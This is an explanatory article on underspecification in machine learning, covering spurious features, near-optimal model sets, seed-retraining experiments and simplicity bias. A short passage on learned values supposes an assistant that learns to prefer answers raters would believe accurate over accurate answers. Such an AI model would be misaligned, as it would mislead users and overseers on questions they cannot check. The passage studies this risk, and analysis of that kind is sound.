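# Underspecified training data and training models to disagree about what it means

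## What does it mean for training data to leave a model's behaviour undecided?

In machine learning, a training procedure is underspecified when it could return many different models that score equally well on data like their training data. Those models can behave quite differently on other kinds of input, and a developer cannot tell from their scores which one she has. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) gave this condition its name in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, although statisticians had described closely related problems long before.

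### Cows on grass, camels on sand

Suppose a developer wants a program that tells cows from camels in photographs. She collects pictures labelled "cow" or "camel", and a training algorithm adjusts the numbers inside a neural network until its outputs match the labels. The result is a predictor, a function that takes an input (here, an image) and returns an output ("cow" or "camel"). The source of her pictures is called the training distribution. Before training, she sets aside some of the pictures at random, and afterwards she counts how many of them the predictor labels correctly. This is called a held-out test, and it helps detect a predictor that has merely memorised its training examples.

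Suppose every cow in her collection stands on grass and every camel on sand. The held-out pictures come from the same source, so they follow the same pattern. A predictor that uses the animal and one that uses the ground will both pass the test. A photograph of a cow in a desert would distinguish the two, but that input is off-distribution, meaning it differs in kind from anything the training distribution supplies.

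| Input | In the training distribution? | Predictor that uses the animal | Predictor that uses the ground |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cow on grass | yes | cow | cow |
| Camel on sand | yes | camel | camel |
| Cow on sand | no | cow | camel |
| Camel on grass | no | camel | cow |

The labels fix the top two rows of the table and leave the bottom two open, each with two possible answers, so four predictors fit the data perfectly. The table shows only two of them. Of the others, one returns "cow" if it finds either a cow or grass, and one returns "cow" only if it finds both. The label of a single cow in the desert rules out two of the four. If a third feature, such as the weather, also matches the label perfectly, six of the eight combinations are open and 2⁶ = 64 predictors fit the data, and real photographs have far more than three features.

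Grass is a spurious feature here because it predicts the label in training but is not what the developer wanted the label to track. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, describe a correlation as spurious when people do not expect it to hold in future as it held in the past. That is a judgement about the task, which the images alone cannot supply. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, point out that someone who wants to recognise birds in city streets needs a predictor that relies on shape, while one for traffic signs should prioritise colour.

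The cow example has a mild and a severe version. Arjovsky and colleagues imagined a collection in which most cows stand in green pastures, so a predictor that uses only the ground gets the occasional cow on a beach wrong. They proposed gathering data in several environments and keeping only the patterns that hold equally well in all of them. If 80% of cows stand on grass in one country and 90% in another, the difference shows that the correlation with grass is spurious. As *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) spells out, this remedy works only if the spurious correlation varies across the training environments. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, considered the severe version, which has no exceptions. In such data, which they call completely correlated, the spurious feature always predicts the label, so a predictor that uses nothing else can reach zero error.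 If 100% of cows stand on grass in every country, the remedy fails because the correlation does not vary.

### The set of predictors that the data cannot separate

D'Amour and colleagues define underspecification for a whole training pipeline. The pipeline takes data from a training distribution P and picks a predictor f from some class F, such as all the functions a given neural network can compute. It aims for a low predictive risk, which is the average of ℓ(f(X), Y) over examples drawn from P, where X is an input, Y is its label, and ℓ is a penalty for returning f(X) when the label is Y. A pipeline is underspecified if it could return many predictors with similar risk. D'Amour and colleagues compare underspecification to a system of linear equations with more unknowns than independent equations, such as x + y = 10, which has many solutions and provides no basis for choosing among them.

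The definition includes the class F, so strictly the data and the model class together leave the behaviour undecided. If the developer had allowed only predictors that cannot use the background, the same photographs would have settled whether the model relies on the animal or the ground.

Lee and colleagues give the set of survivors a precise form. Their Definition 1 reads, in slightly simplified notation:

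F^ε = { f ∈ F : L(f) ≤ ε }

L(f) is the risk of f on the training distribution, as above. The tolerance ε (epsilon) is zero or slightly more. The near-optimal set F^ε contains every predictor in the class whose risk is within that tolerance. Each predictor in the set is one hypothesis about what the labels meant. For the severe cow data, the set includes both "the label names the animal" and "the label names the ground".

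Predictors in this set can rarely disagree on inputs from the training distribution. If risk is the error rate, two predictors that each err on at most 1% of inputs can differ on at most 2%, because at least one of them must be wrong wherever they differ. No such limit applies outside the training distribution. The predictor that uses the ground and the one that uses the animal agree on every training photograph but disagree on every photograph of a cow on sand.

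The older literature mostly dealt with differences on familiar data. In *Statistical Modeling* (2001), Breiman described a "Rashomon effect", named after the Japanese film in which four witnesses report the same facts but tell very different stories. His simplest case is a regression in which a statistician wants the best five of 30 candidate variables, a choice with about 140,000 possibilities. Breiman gave three equations with errors within 1% of one another, and only one variable appears in more than one of them. He had also trained a small neural network 100 times on simple three-dimensional data, with new random starting weights each time, and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error. He worried about explanation, because each equation implies a different answer about which variables are important. Aaron Fisher, Cynthia Rudin and Francesca Dominici later studied whole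 classes of well-fitting models in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018), and "Rashomon set" became another name for the near-optimal set.

*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) studies conflicting predictions rather than conflicting explanations. Marx and colleagues define a problem as having predictive multiplicity if some model nearly as accurate as the best one gives a different answer for at least one training example. They measure the allowed gap in error from the best achievable error, whereas Lee and colleagues measure it from zero, which matters when no model is close to perfect. On a well-known dataset about whether defendants reoffend, a model only 1% less accurate than the best one contradicted it on over 17% of individuals. Marx and colleagues also prove that the share of conflicting answers cannot exceed the allowed gap plus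 twice the best model's error rate. Their smallest example reaches this limit, since the best linear classifiers each get 25 of 100 points wrong and any two of them differ on 50.

Given that bound, higher accuracy mostly solves the problem on familiar inputs, but it may not on unfamiliar ones. D'Amour (2021) observes in *Revisiting Rashomon* that developers improved accuracy by searching ever larger model classes, and that the most accurate models often rely on features that people cannot see or would not use. A more accurate model may therefore have more alternatives that match its accuracy, even though they have less room to disagree with it on the test set.

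Terminology in this area is inconsistent. *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling* (Ley, Tang and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "model indeterminacy" and reserves the narrower term "underspecification set" for the models produced by changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the arbitrary choices made during training. Those models are a sample from the near-optimal set, and possibly an unrepresentative one.

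### Two different failures

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from structural conflict, an older explanation of why models that pass their tests go wrong in use. In a structural conflict, a model needs the spurious feature to get the best possible training score. They cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The doctors may have known things about the patient that no photograph shows. If so, the ink carries real information about the diagnosis, and a predictor that ignores it will score worse, even though only such a predictor would be useful for a patient no doctor has examined yet.

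Arjovsky and colleagues give a numerical example in which minimising training error favours a predictor that relies mostly on an effect of the quantity it predicts. Y equals a cause X₁ plus random noise with variance 10, and X₂ equals Y plus noise with variance 1. X₂ is therefore an effect of Y, and someone could change it without changing Y. The best linear predictor of Y is (1/11)X₁ + (10/11)X₂, with an average squared error of about 0.9. The predictor that uses only the cause has an error of 10, so no procedure that minimises training error will return it. But if someone sets X₂ to a million, which is the paper's own extreme case, the predictor with the lower training error puts Y at around 909,000, even though Y has not changed.

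When training data is underspecified, the right predictor scores just as well as the wrong one, so nothing selects the right one. D'Amour and colleagues think this is the usual situation in perception tasks, because the relevant part of the input is often enough to recover the label with high certainty. For example, a model can recognise a cow from the animal alone, so it can ignore the grass without losing accuracy. The data leaves the choice open because some combinations of features, such as a cow on sand, never occur in it.

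The two accounts make different predictions about two models trained on the same data with the same code but different random seeds. If the conflict is structural, both models should show the same defect, because the training objective pushes both towards the same flawed optimum. If the pipeline is underspecified, the models can have equal test scores but fail in different places, as D'Amour and colleagues found in image, language and medical systems. Such differences are evidence of underspecification, but a shared defect does not rule it out, because the training procedure might favour the same easy feature every time even though the near-optimal set contains a better predictor. D'Amour and colleagues therefore call their retraining experiments a conservative indicator of underspecification.

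The distinction also determines which remedies could work. With underspecification, the intended predictor is already in the near-optimal set, so searching that set could find it. If there is a structural conflict and the tolerance is small, the intended predictor is outside the set, so the developer needs different data or a different training objective.

### One epidemic curve, two forecasts

Underspecification needs neither a neural network nor a spurious feature. D'Amour and colleagues show it in the standard model of an epidemic, which divides a population of N people into S susceptible, I infected and R recovered. The number β (beta) is the transmission rate, roughly how many people one infected person infects per day while nearly everyone is still susceptible. D is the average number of days that a person stays infectious. The infected group changes at the rate

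dI/dt = β(I/N)S − I/D

where the first term counts new infections and the second recoveries. D'Amour and colleagues generated their data from this very model, so that the form of the model was exactly right and the fitting procedure had only to recover β and D.

Early in an epidemic almost everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and the equation simplifies to dI/dt ≈ (β − 1/D)I. Infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. Case counts from this period can therefore be used to estimate that difference, but not β or D separately.

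For example, one disease might have β = 0.3 and D = 5 days, and another β = 0.15 and D = 20 days. Their growth rates are 0.3 − 0.2 and 0.15 − 0.05, both 0.1 a day, so the number of people infected with each disease doubles about every seven days.

To find the peak, work with shares of the population, s = S/N and i = I/N, and write R₀ = βD for the number of people whom one case infects at the outset. Dividing the rate of change of i by that of s gives di/ds = −1 + 1/(R₀s). Integrating, the quantity i + s − (1/R₀) ln s stays constant throughout the epidemic. At the start i is near 0 and s near 1, so the constant is 1. Infections peak when new cases just balance recoveries, which happens at s = 1/R₀. Putting that in gives the standard formula, as in *The SIR model of an epidemic* (2021):

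peak share infected = 1 − 1/R₀ + (1/R₀) ln(1/R₀)

| | β = 0.3, D = 5 | β = 0.15, D = 20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early growth rate, β − 1/D | 0.1 a day | 0.1 a day |
| R₀ = βD | 1.5 | 3 |
| Share still susceptible at the peak, 1/R₀ | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| Peak share infected | 1 − 0.667 − 0.270 = 0.063 | 1 − 0.333 − 0.366 = 0.300 |

So although both forecasts start from the same early curve, one has about 6% of the population infected at the same time and the other has about 30%. In a city of a million people, that is 63,000 cases compared with 300,000.

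A few more weeks of counts would not help much. By the time 1% of the population has caught the disease, the growth rates are 0.097 and 0.0985 a day, and ordinary noise in case reports would probably hide the difference. In the simulations, the pair that the fitting procedure returned depended on its starting value of D, and two fits that matched the observed data identically gave peaks orders of magnitude apart.

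Epidemiologists resolve this with another kind of information. Studies of the virus in patients help estimate D, and surveys of who meets whom help estimate β. A clinical finding that people are infectious for five days, not twenty, would settle the example above. This is disambiguation, which means choosing among hypotheses using information that the training data did not contain.

### From labels to values

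A system can learn labels or rankings from examples. Here, a learned value is whatever a trained system uses to rank outcomes or actions. It may be an explicit component, such as a reward model, which is a network trained on human judgements to score another system's outputs. It may also be the effective goal of a policy (a system that chooses actions), which observers can only infer from the policy's behaviour. The extension of a value is the set of rankings it produces in situations unlike any in the system's training.

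The definitions carry over to preferences with little change. Let v be a function that gives every outcome a number, and let the training data be pairs of outcomes with a record of which one a person preferred. An error is a pair that v ranks in the opposite order to the recorded preference. The near-optimal set is then every v in the class whose error rate on the training distribution is at most ε. Definition 1 applies whether the output is an animal's name or a score, so if two considerations always went together in the judgements, a v based on either one fits the data.

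An assistant might be trained with raters who prefer accurate answers and see only questions they can check without mistakes. "Prefer the accurate answer" and "prefer the answer that a rater would take to be accurate" would then rank every pair in the data the same way, but differ on questions too hard for any rater. If the raters sometimes accepted a confident mistake as accurate, this would be structural conflict rather than underspecification, because the value that tracks the raters' beliefs would fit the data better than the intended one, which could drop out of the near-optimal set. This argument relies only on the form of the definitions, so it shows that values can be underspecified but not how often this happens in real systems.

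Teney and colleagues define an "underspecification gap" as the difference between the information in a dataset and the information a system needs to perform as desired. The gap is easy to close for the cow in the desert, because anyone who looks at the picture can supply the missing label. It can be harder to close for a value, which may have to extend to situations that its training data had no terms to describe, because the system has come to represent the world in different objects and properties. Even when the new case is easy to describe, the people who gave the original judgements may never have formed a view of it, and so could not yet supply the missing label.

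## How differently do equally good models behave on unfamiliar inputs?

Models with the same held-out score can differ on unfamiliar inputs by a fraction of a percentage point or by more than 70 points, depending on what the inputs test. Most of the evidence comes from training the same network many times, changing only the random seed, and comparing the results.

### The retraining protocol

D'Amour and colleagues used the same procedure in image recognition, medicine and language. They took a working training pipeline, made a small change that should not matter (usually a new random seed), and retrained the model, typically between 10 and 100 times. They confirmed that the resulting models had nearly the same held-out score, which places them all in the near-optimal set. Finally, they ran stress tests, which check a particular behaviour that the held-out score does not cover. Some stress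 tests split the ordinary test set into groups, such as patients with different skin types. Others use inputs from a new source, such as an unfamiliar camera, or change a detail of the input that should not affect the output and check whether it does.

A failure that all the models share could come from structural conflict, so D'Amour and colleagues looked for differences between the models. They checked three properties of those differences:

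- **Size.** They compared the spread of stress-test scores with the spread of held-out scores, or with an outside yardstick such as the gap between different network designs.
- **Unpredictability.** If the model with the best held-out score also did best on the stress test, a developer could simply pick that model, and the tolerance ε would have been too loose. They measured this with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two scores put the models in the same order and near 0 when the two orders are unrelated.
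- **Systematic difference.** Models that guess on hard inputs will get different scores by luck. They used statistical tests, or inspected the outputs, to see whether the models really processed inputs differently.

They ran the unpredictability check only where they had enough models, so the evidence is stronger in some fields than in others.

### Image classifiers

The largest set of image models was 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, trained on ImageNet photographs. D'Amour and colleagues also tested 30 copies of Big Transfer (BiT), a larger network. All 30 started from the same weights, learned from a much bigger image collection (pretraining), and differed only in their further training on ImageNet (fine-tuning).

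The stress tests were ImageNet-C, which contains corrupted versions of the held-out photographs, and ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings and positions. The table gives the average accuracy across copies of the model, with the standard deviation in percentage points in brackets.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary held-out photographs | 75.9% (0.11) | 86.2% (0.09) |
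| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 models' scores were about 20 times as spread out on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. This spread is too large to be due to chance. If each model's answers to the 50,000 pixelated images were independent trials with the same chance of success, the standard deviation of the scores would be only about 0.18 points. A model's accuracy on ordinary images also did little to predict its accuracy on corrupted ones, since the confidence interval for every correlation between the two included zero. With 50 models, though, an observed correlation has to exceed about 0.28 before its interval excludes zero, so this check could have missed a weak relationship.

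The ResNet-50 copies differed less on ObjectNet, where their scores had a standard deviation of 0.2 points, about twice the figure for ordinary photographs of the same kinds of object. D'Amour and colleagues calculated that if errors fell on the copies at random, scores would vary as much as they did with a probability of 0.002 on ObjectNet and 0.203 on the ordinary test. The differences on ObjectNet therefore seem real but small. Among the BiT copies, accuracy on the ordinary test had a correlation of 0.47 with accuracy on ObjectNet, so a developer who picked the copy with the best ordinary score could expect it to do somewhat better there.

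Models with similar accuracy can give very different answers. Two copies of ResNet-50 gave different labels to 24.5% of ordinary photographs from the 113 categories that ImageNet shares with ObjectNet. On ObjectNet, they disagreed about 50.9% of photographs, even though their accuracies were almost identical. They can disagree this often because both are usually wrong on ObjectNet and can choose different wrong labels.

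The higher error rate explains much of that rise. On the full ordinary test, the copies misclassified 24.1% of images and disagreed on 16.0%, or about 0.66 disagreements per error. On ObjectNet, they misclassified 74.1% and disagreed on 50.9%, or about 0.69 per error. Because disagreement rose roughly in step with the error rate, the ObjectNet figure does not prove that each copy learned its own distinct rule, but the seed did partly determine the label for about half of the photographs.

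D'Amour and colleagues also proved that a change in the inputs can harm one model and spare its equals. They studied a simple network of the form

f(x) = θᵀσ(Wx)

where W is a table of random numbers that training never changes, σ is a fixed nonlinear function, and θ contains the weights that training adjusts. For very large networks and datasets, two independent choices of W give indistinguishable errors on familiar data. Yet for any particular choice W₀, there is a small constant shift of the inputs that roughly triples the error of the network built on W₀ while barely affecting a network built on another W. Someone has to know W₀ to construct the shift, so real data may rarely contain one so damaging. The proof still gives a reason to repeat stress tests after retraining, even if the code and data are the same.

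### Medical models

Medical test sets are often small, which makes it harder to tell real differences from luck. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, then tested them on images from a type of camera that was absent from training. They scored each copy by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a diseased eye above a healthy one. The test set from the new camera had only 287 images, compared with 3,712 in the standard test set. Sampling noise shrinks with the square root of the number of images, so noise alone could make scores about 3.6 times as variable on the smaller set. After accounting for the different sizes, they still found more variation on the new camera (one-sided p = 0.007).

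They also compared the calibration of two copies, meaning how well their predicted probabilities matched the actual frequency of disease. The two copies' calibration curves were nearly identical for each of the four familiar cameras but clearly different for the fifth. A clinic that used a fixed risk threshold could therefore refer different patients depending on which copy it installed.

The evidence on skin conditions is much weaker. Ten copies of a network for classifying these conditions varied more in accuracy within some skin types than on the whole test set. To see whether the small size of these groups explained this, D'Amour and colleagues shuffled the skin-type labels among the images and measured how much the copies' accuracy varied within the resulting random groups.

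| Skin type (Fitzpatrick scale) | Test images | Probability of at least this much variation in random groups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| II | 437 | 0.29 |
| III | 2,619 | 0.54 |
| IV | 798 | 0.03 |
| V | 109 | 0.42 |

Sampling noise explains the results for types II, III and V. Type IV stands out, but if the four tests were independent, at least one would give a p-value of 0.03 or lower by chance about 11% of the time. These results, which D'Amour and colleagues call exploratory, are not good evidence that the seed affects how fairly the model treats patients.

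Hospital records provided a more informative test, because D'Amour and colleagues could alter a suspected shortcut directly. The models predicted acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead, using data from 703,782 patients. Doctors diagnose this injury from blood tests, and hospital routine influences when staff order those tests and which others they order with them. A model could use these habits instead of the patient's physiology. The researchers trained 15 models, using five seeds for each of three types of recurrent unit (the component that carries information from one time step to the next). The models' scores on the main accuracy measure were close but not quite equal, ranging from 34.59 to 36.61.

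The researchers then shifted the time of day in the test records and removed blood tests that were not directly relevant to the diagnosis. Performance fell, and the models' scores spread further apart. The changes also reversed some decisions by two models that differed only in their seed, mostly in different cases for each model. In a preliminary experiment, a model trained without the time of day did just as well on ordinary records. If that result holds, the near-optimal set contained a model that did not rely on the time of day.

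Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025), in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, found another avoidable defect in models that predict ten-year survival for prostate cancer patients, using 85,432 patient records. Clinicians expect predicted survival never to rise as the cancer stage gets worse, if everything else about the patient stays the same. A neural network and a model built from decision trees both violated this expectation, in different ways. Because these are two kinds of model, the difference between them is weaker evidence of underspecification than a difference between models that vary only in random seed. But Vallon and colleagues then surveyed clinicians about which features should affect predicted survival in only one direction, and constrained the tree-based model to match their answers. It performed no worse, so the data had not required the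 violations.

Even linear models can have this problem. Polygenic risk scores add up the effects of many genetic variants to predict a trait, and some variants occur together so often that researchers keep only one from each cluster. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 scores for pressure inside the eye, varying which variant represented each cluster. The scores performed about equally well on British participants in the UK Biobank, a large medical database, but their performance varied far more on participants classified as non-British. The rank correlation between performance on the two groups was only 0.135. A standard method for choosing the representatives did slightly better than random choice on the British group and no better on the other. A likely reason is that a representative is useful only where it tends to occur with the variant that actually affects the trait, and how often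 they occur together can differ between groups.

### Language models

Equally good models differ most on a test that makes one specific shortcut fail. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second. In ordinary training data, the first often does imply the second when they share many words, so a model can do well by counting shared words. The HANS test set contains pairs for which this shortcut gives the wrong answer. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply "The doctor paid the actor", although every word of the second sentence appears in the first.

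McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, a pretrained language model, on a dataset of sentence pairs called MNLI. The copies differed only in the initial weights of a small classifier on top and in the order of the training examples. All of them scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on held-out MNLI pairs. The table gives their accuracy on HANS pairs in which the two sentences share words but the first does not imply the second.

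| Type of sentence pair | Lowest | Highest | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| With a prepositional phrase | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| With a relative clause | 9% | 67% | 33% |
| With a conjunction | 12% | 72% | 45% |
| Passive | 0% | 4% | 1% |
| All five types together | 5% | 55% | 28% |

On the swapped pairs, accuracy ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%. The worst copy got every pair wrong, accepting inferences such as "the doctor visited the lawyer, so the lawyer visited the doctor." The standard deviation across copies was 17 points, whereas independent guesses would have produced about 4 points even if there had been only 100 pairs.

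Even the best copies in the table did only modestly better than the 50% expected from random guessing, and most did worse. Nearly all the copies failed on passive sentences. Retraining therefore produced a wide range of imperfect models, but some defects hardly varied, perhaps because the networks shared a preference for easy patterns (simplicity bias).

On the ordinary test, the copies had similar average scores and also gave similar answers to individual examples. Any two of them agreed on 93.1% of labels. All 100 copies got the same 6,526 of the 9,815 examples right and the same 526 wrong. A developer could not have foreseen the HANS results from these figures.

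Some evidence suggests that the better and worse copies are different kinds of solution. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues examined the same 100 models in 2022 and found that the models that used syntax and the ones that relied on shared words lay in separate basins, which are regions of weight settings where training error stays low. A straight line between two basins passes through settings with higher error, although a curved path can avoid them, as Ley and colleagues note in their review of earlier work.

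D'Amour and colleagues repeated the experiment with a larger version of BERT and also varied the pretraining, using five different seeds. They fine-tuned each of the five pretrained models 20 times. The 100 final models scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on MNLI, but their rankings on MNLI and HANS had a correlation of only 0.07. MNLI accuracy was a better guide to how they handled spelling errors, with correlations of 0.40 and 0.43 on the two versions of the spelling test. Scores on different stress tests were mostly only weakly correlated with one another, so a developer could not use one test to predict results on the rest.

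The same five pretrained copies varied in their use of gender stereotypes. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned them to judge how similar two sentences are, and computed a gap for each occupation. For doctors it is

gap = s(woman, doctor) − s(man, doctor)

where s(woman, doctor) is the model's similarity score for two sentences that are identical except that one is about a woman and the other about a doctor. They then compared these gaps with the percentage of women in each occupation in the United States. Depending on the seeds, the correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. The models' scores on the ordinary similarity test were much closer, between 0.87 and 0.90, and were only weakly related to the gender correlation. A model could therefore judge similarity well without following the employment statistics closely. The correlation measures how consistently a model's gaps follow the statistics, though,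 and a model with tiny gaps could still have a high correlation.

In a related task, the model had to decide whom a pronoun referred to. Across seeds, accuracy stayed between 96.0% and 96.5%, while the correlation with employment statistics ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Earlier researchers had found a range of 0.31 to 0.55 across different types of model, so changing the seed affected the correlation about as much as changing the type of model.

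### When ordinary accuracy predicts accuracy elsewhere

Stress tests like HANS target a known weakness, so they may exaggerate how much equally good models differ in general. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues studied a broad range of changes in the data. They trained models with different designs, settings, seeds and amounts of data, then plotted each model's accuracy on unfamiliar inputs against its accuracy on familiar ones. After they rescaled the axes, the points often fell close to a straight line. Accuracy usually dropped on the unfamiliar inputs, but by a predictable amount.

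They measured the fit with R², the share of the variation that the line accounts for.

| Training data | Unfamiliar test data | R² | Models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | CIFAR-10.2, a new collection made in a similar way | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, a new collection made in a similar way | 0.996 | 219 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Later years, scored on the worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
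| Wildlife photographs, models pretrained on ImageNet | New camera locations | 0.881 | 66 |
| Wildlife photographs, models trained from scratch | New camera locations | 0.536 | 63 |

These results show that ordinary accuracy can be informative about performance on new data. For the first three rows, a developer who improves the held-out score can expect a better score on the unfamiliar data too.

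They are still compatible with underspecification, because R² depends on how much the models vary overall. Suppose accuracy on the unfamiliar inputs has a standard deviation of 15 points across all the models in a study, and R² is 0.99. The standard deviation around the line is then about 15 × √(1 − 0.99) = 1.5 points. That is much less than the difference between a poor model and a good one, but more than many of the seed effects on ImageNet-C. D'Amour and colleagues studied this remaining variation by comparing models with the same held-out score. A plot of accuracies also doesn't show whether two models get the same inputs wrong, as the ObjectNet disagreements illustrate.

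Miller and colleagues also found cases that did not follow the line. In the most striking, models had to sort tissue samples from breast cancer patients into those with and without tumour tissue. Among models with 95% accuracy on samples from familiar hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95%. Hospitals differ in how they stain and photograph tissue. Training on heavily altered copies of the images significantly reduced the variation but did not eliminate it. The variation remained large after they averaged ten runs of each type of model, so seeds were not the only cause.

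Their other exceptions include some artificial corruptions, especially random noise added to each pixel. Plausibly, the line holds when new data makes the task harder for all models in a similar way, and fails when the new data separates features that different models rely on. HANS was designed to separate such features. A developer who does not know which features her model uses cannot tell in advance which kind of change the new data will bring.

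### How much of the variation is luck with the test set?

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, raised a different objection, that a model may appear better than others trained the same way only because it got a few more of those particular test images right. He trained a network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10 with different seeds. Its accuracy averaged 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 points, and the best run beat the worst by 1.4 points. He then split the 10,000 test images in half. The quarter of runs that did best on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other, so almost none of their advantage carried over to new images.

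To estimate the real variation, Jordan subtracts the part that luck would produce:

real variance ≈ variance of test accuracy − (1/n²) Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)

Here n is the number of test images and εᵢ is the fraction of runs that get image i wrong. The subtracted term is the variance one would see if a run's errors on different images were independent. (The exact formula also multiplies the result by n/(n − 1), which is practically 1 for a large test set.) For CIFAR-10, independent errors would give a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the observed figure was 0.149. The difference of the squares is about 0.0012, whose square root is about 0.034. Jordan's estimate, from unrounded numbers, is 0.033 points.

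So when networks like these are trained fully, no seed is meaningfully better than another on familiar data. This leaves little reason to retry seeds in search of a better model, but it supports the retraining protocol's premise that the models are equally accurate.

Equally accurate networks can label the same image differently. One CIFAR-10 image got the right label from 36.2% of the 60,000 networks and another from 60.7%, so whether a network labeled either image correctly depended on its seed. Explanations for a prediction can also differ. Ley and colleagues trained 1,000 small networks on financial data, changing only the initial weights, and found that explanations for the same prediction often conflicted between networks with similar accuracy.

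Variation on unfamiliar inputs remained after Jordan's correction. He trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet and estimated a real standard deviation in accuracy of 0.034 points on the ordinary test, 0.071 on ImageNet-V2, and 0.257 on ImageNet-Sketch, which contains drawings of the same kinds of object. He estimates that a typical set of 50 runs would include two whose accuracy on sketches differs by more than a point. He reports the same pattern on two other shifted test sets and writes that nobody knows why it occurs. His results support the claim that seeds matter more on unfamiliar data, although a quarter of a point is much smaller than the differences on HANS.

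Jordan found one more exception when the larger version of BERT was fine-tuned on only 3,668 examples. The real deviation was 2.08 points even on familiar data, because training was unstable and some runs went badly, so those models were not equally good to begin with. Such instability cannot explain the HANS results of D'Amour and colleagues, whose models stayed within about a point of one another on MNLI. Jordan's objection is stronger against their skin-type results, where the groups were small and their own shuffling test showed mostly noise.

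### Do pretraining and scale narrow the differences?

Copies of BiT differed less than copies of ResNet-50 on some measures and more on others. Two BiT copies disagreed on 25.3% of ObjectNet photographs, half the figure for ResNet-50. BiT made fewer errors, but it also had fewer disagreements per error, about 0.53 compared with 0.69. On pixelated images, the standard deviation in accuracy across copies was 0.8 points for BiT and 2.4 for ResNet-50. But BiT's was higher on images with altered contrast (1.9 versus 0.8) and on ObjectNet (0.5 versus 0.2). Part of the difference on the contrast images may be because ResNet-50 was right on only 9% of them, which left its copies little room to differ.

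The BiT copies all started from the same pretrained weights, whereas each ResNet-50 copy started from scratch. This also gave the BiT copies an advantage that is easy to mistake for an effect of scale, because their results included variation from fine-tuning but not from pretraining.

The BERT experiments suggest that this omission matters. When D'Amour and colleagues also varied the pretraining seed, models fine-tuned from the same pretrained copy tended to cluster in how closely they followed gender statistics, particularly in the pronoun task. The five pretrained copies' scores also spanned 3.35 points on StereoSet, which combines how well a language model recognises sensible text with how well it avoids stereotypes. That range was wider than the gap between the top six models on the public leaderboard in October 2020, even though those models differed in size, design and training data.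 A company that fine-tunes one released model many times would not see this variation between pretrained copies.

Starting from the same pretrained model does not guarantee similar behaviour either. McCoy and colleagues' 100 copies of BERT started with identical pretrained weights, but their accuracy on swapped sentences still ranged from 0% to 66%. Miller and colleagues found that, on the tissue samples, pretraining on ImageNet did not make accuracy at familiar hospitals a better predictor of accuracy at a new one.

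Pretraining and scale clearly raised average accuracy on the corrupted images and ObjectNet, and they made BiT's individual answers more consistent, but they did not reliably narrow the differences in accuracy between copies. D'Amour and colleagues conjecture that underspecification could account for a growing share of the remaining errors as models improve, because larger models fix the mistakes that all copies used to share. The larger BERT in their experiments had only 340 million parameters, so their results don't show what happens in the far larger models of 2026.

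## Why does repeating the training not reveal the alternatives?

Systematic disagreement between retrained copies of a model is evidence of underspecification. Agreement is much weaker evidence that the data is well specified, because all the runs may have reached the same hypothesis and missed others that fit the training data about as well. For example, nearly all of McCoy and colleagues' copies of BERT failed on passive sentences.

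A major reason is simplicity bias, the tendency of gradient-trained networks to rely on the easiest feature that fits the data and ignore the others. Retraining with a new random seed usually doesn't change which feature is easiest.

### A digit above a photograph

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built images that contain two clues to the label. Each image has a handwritten digit from MNIST in the top half and a small photograph from CIFAR-10 in the bottom half. Images in one class always pair a 0 with a car, and images in the other always pair a 1 with a truck. Four standard image networks, trained on 50,000 of these images, all reached essentially perfect test accuracy.

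To find out which half the networks used, Shah and colleagues scrambled one half at a time, replacing it with the same half of a randomly chosen image so that it carried no information about the label. The table gives the networks' AUC, which is 1 for a perfect ranking of the two classes and about 0.5 for guessing.

| Test images | AUC of the four networks |
| --- | --- |
| Unaltered | 1.00 |
| Photograph scrambled | 1.00 |
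| Digit scrambled | 0.50 to 0.53 |

Two other pairings of digits and photographs gave nearly the same results. Scrambling the photograph also left the networks' confidence essentially unchanged, so a 0 above a truck got the same confident answer as a 0 above a car.

The photograph was not too hard to learn. GoogLeNet, one of the four networks, told cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when it had only the photographs. A predictor that used the photograph alone would therefore fall outside the near-optimal set if the tolerance ε were below 4.6%.

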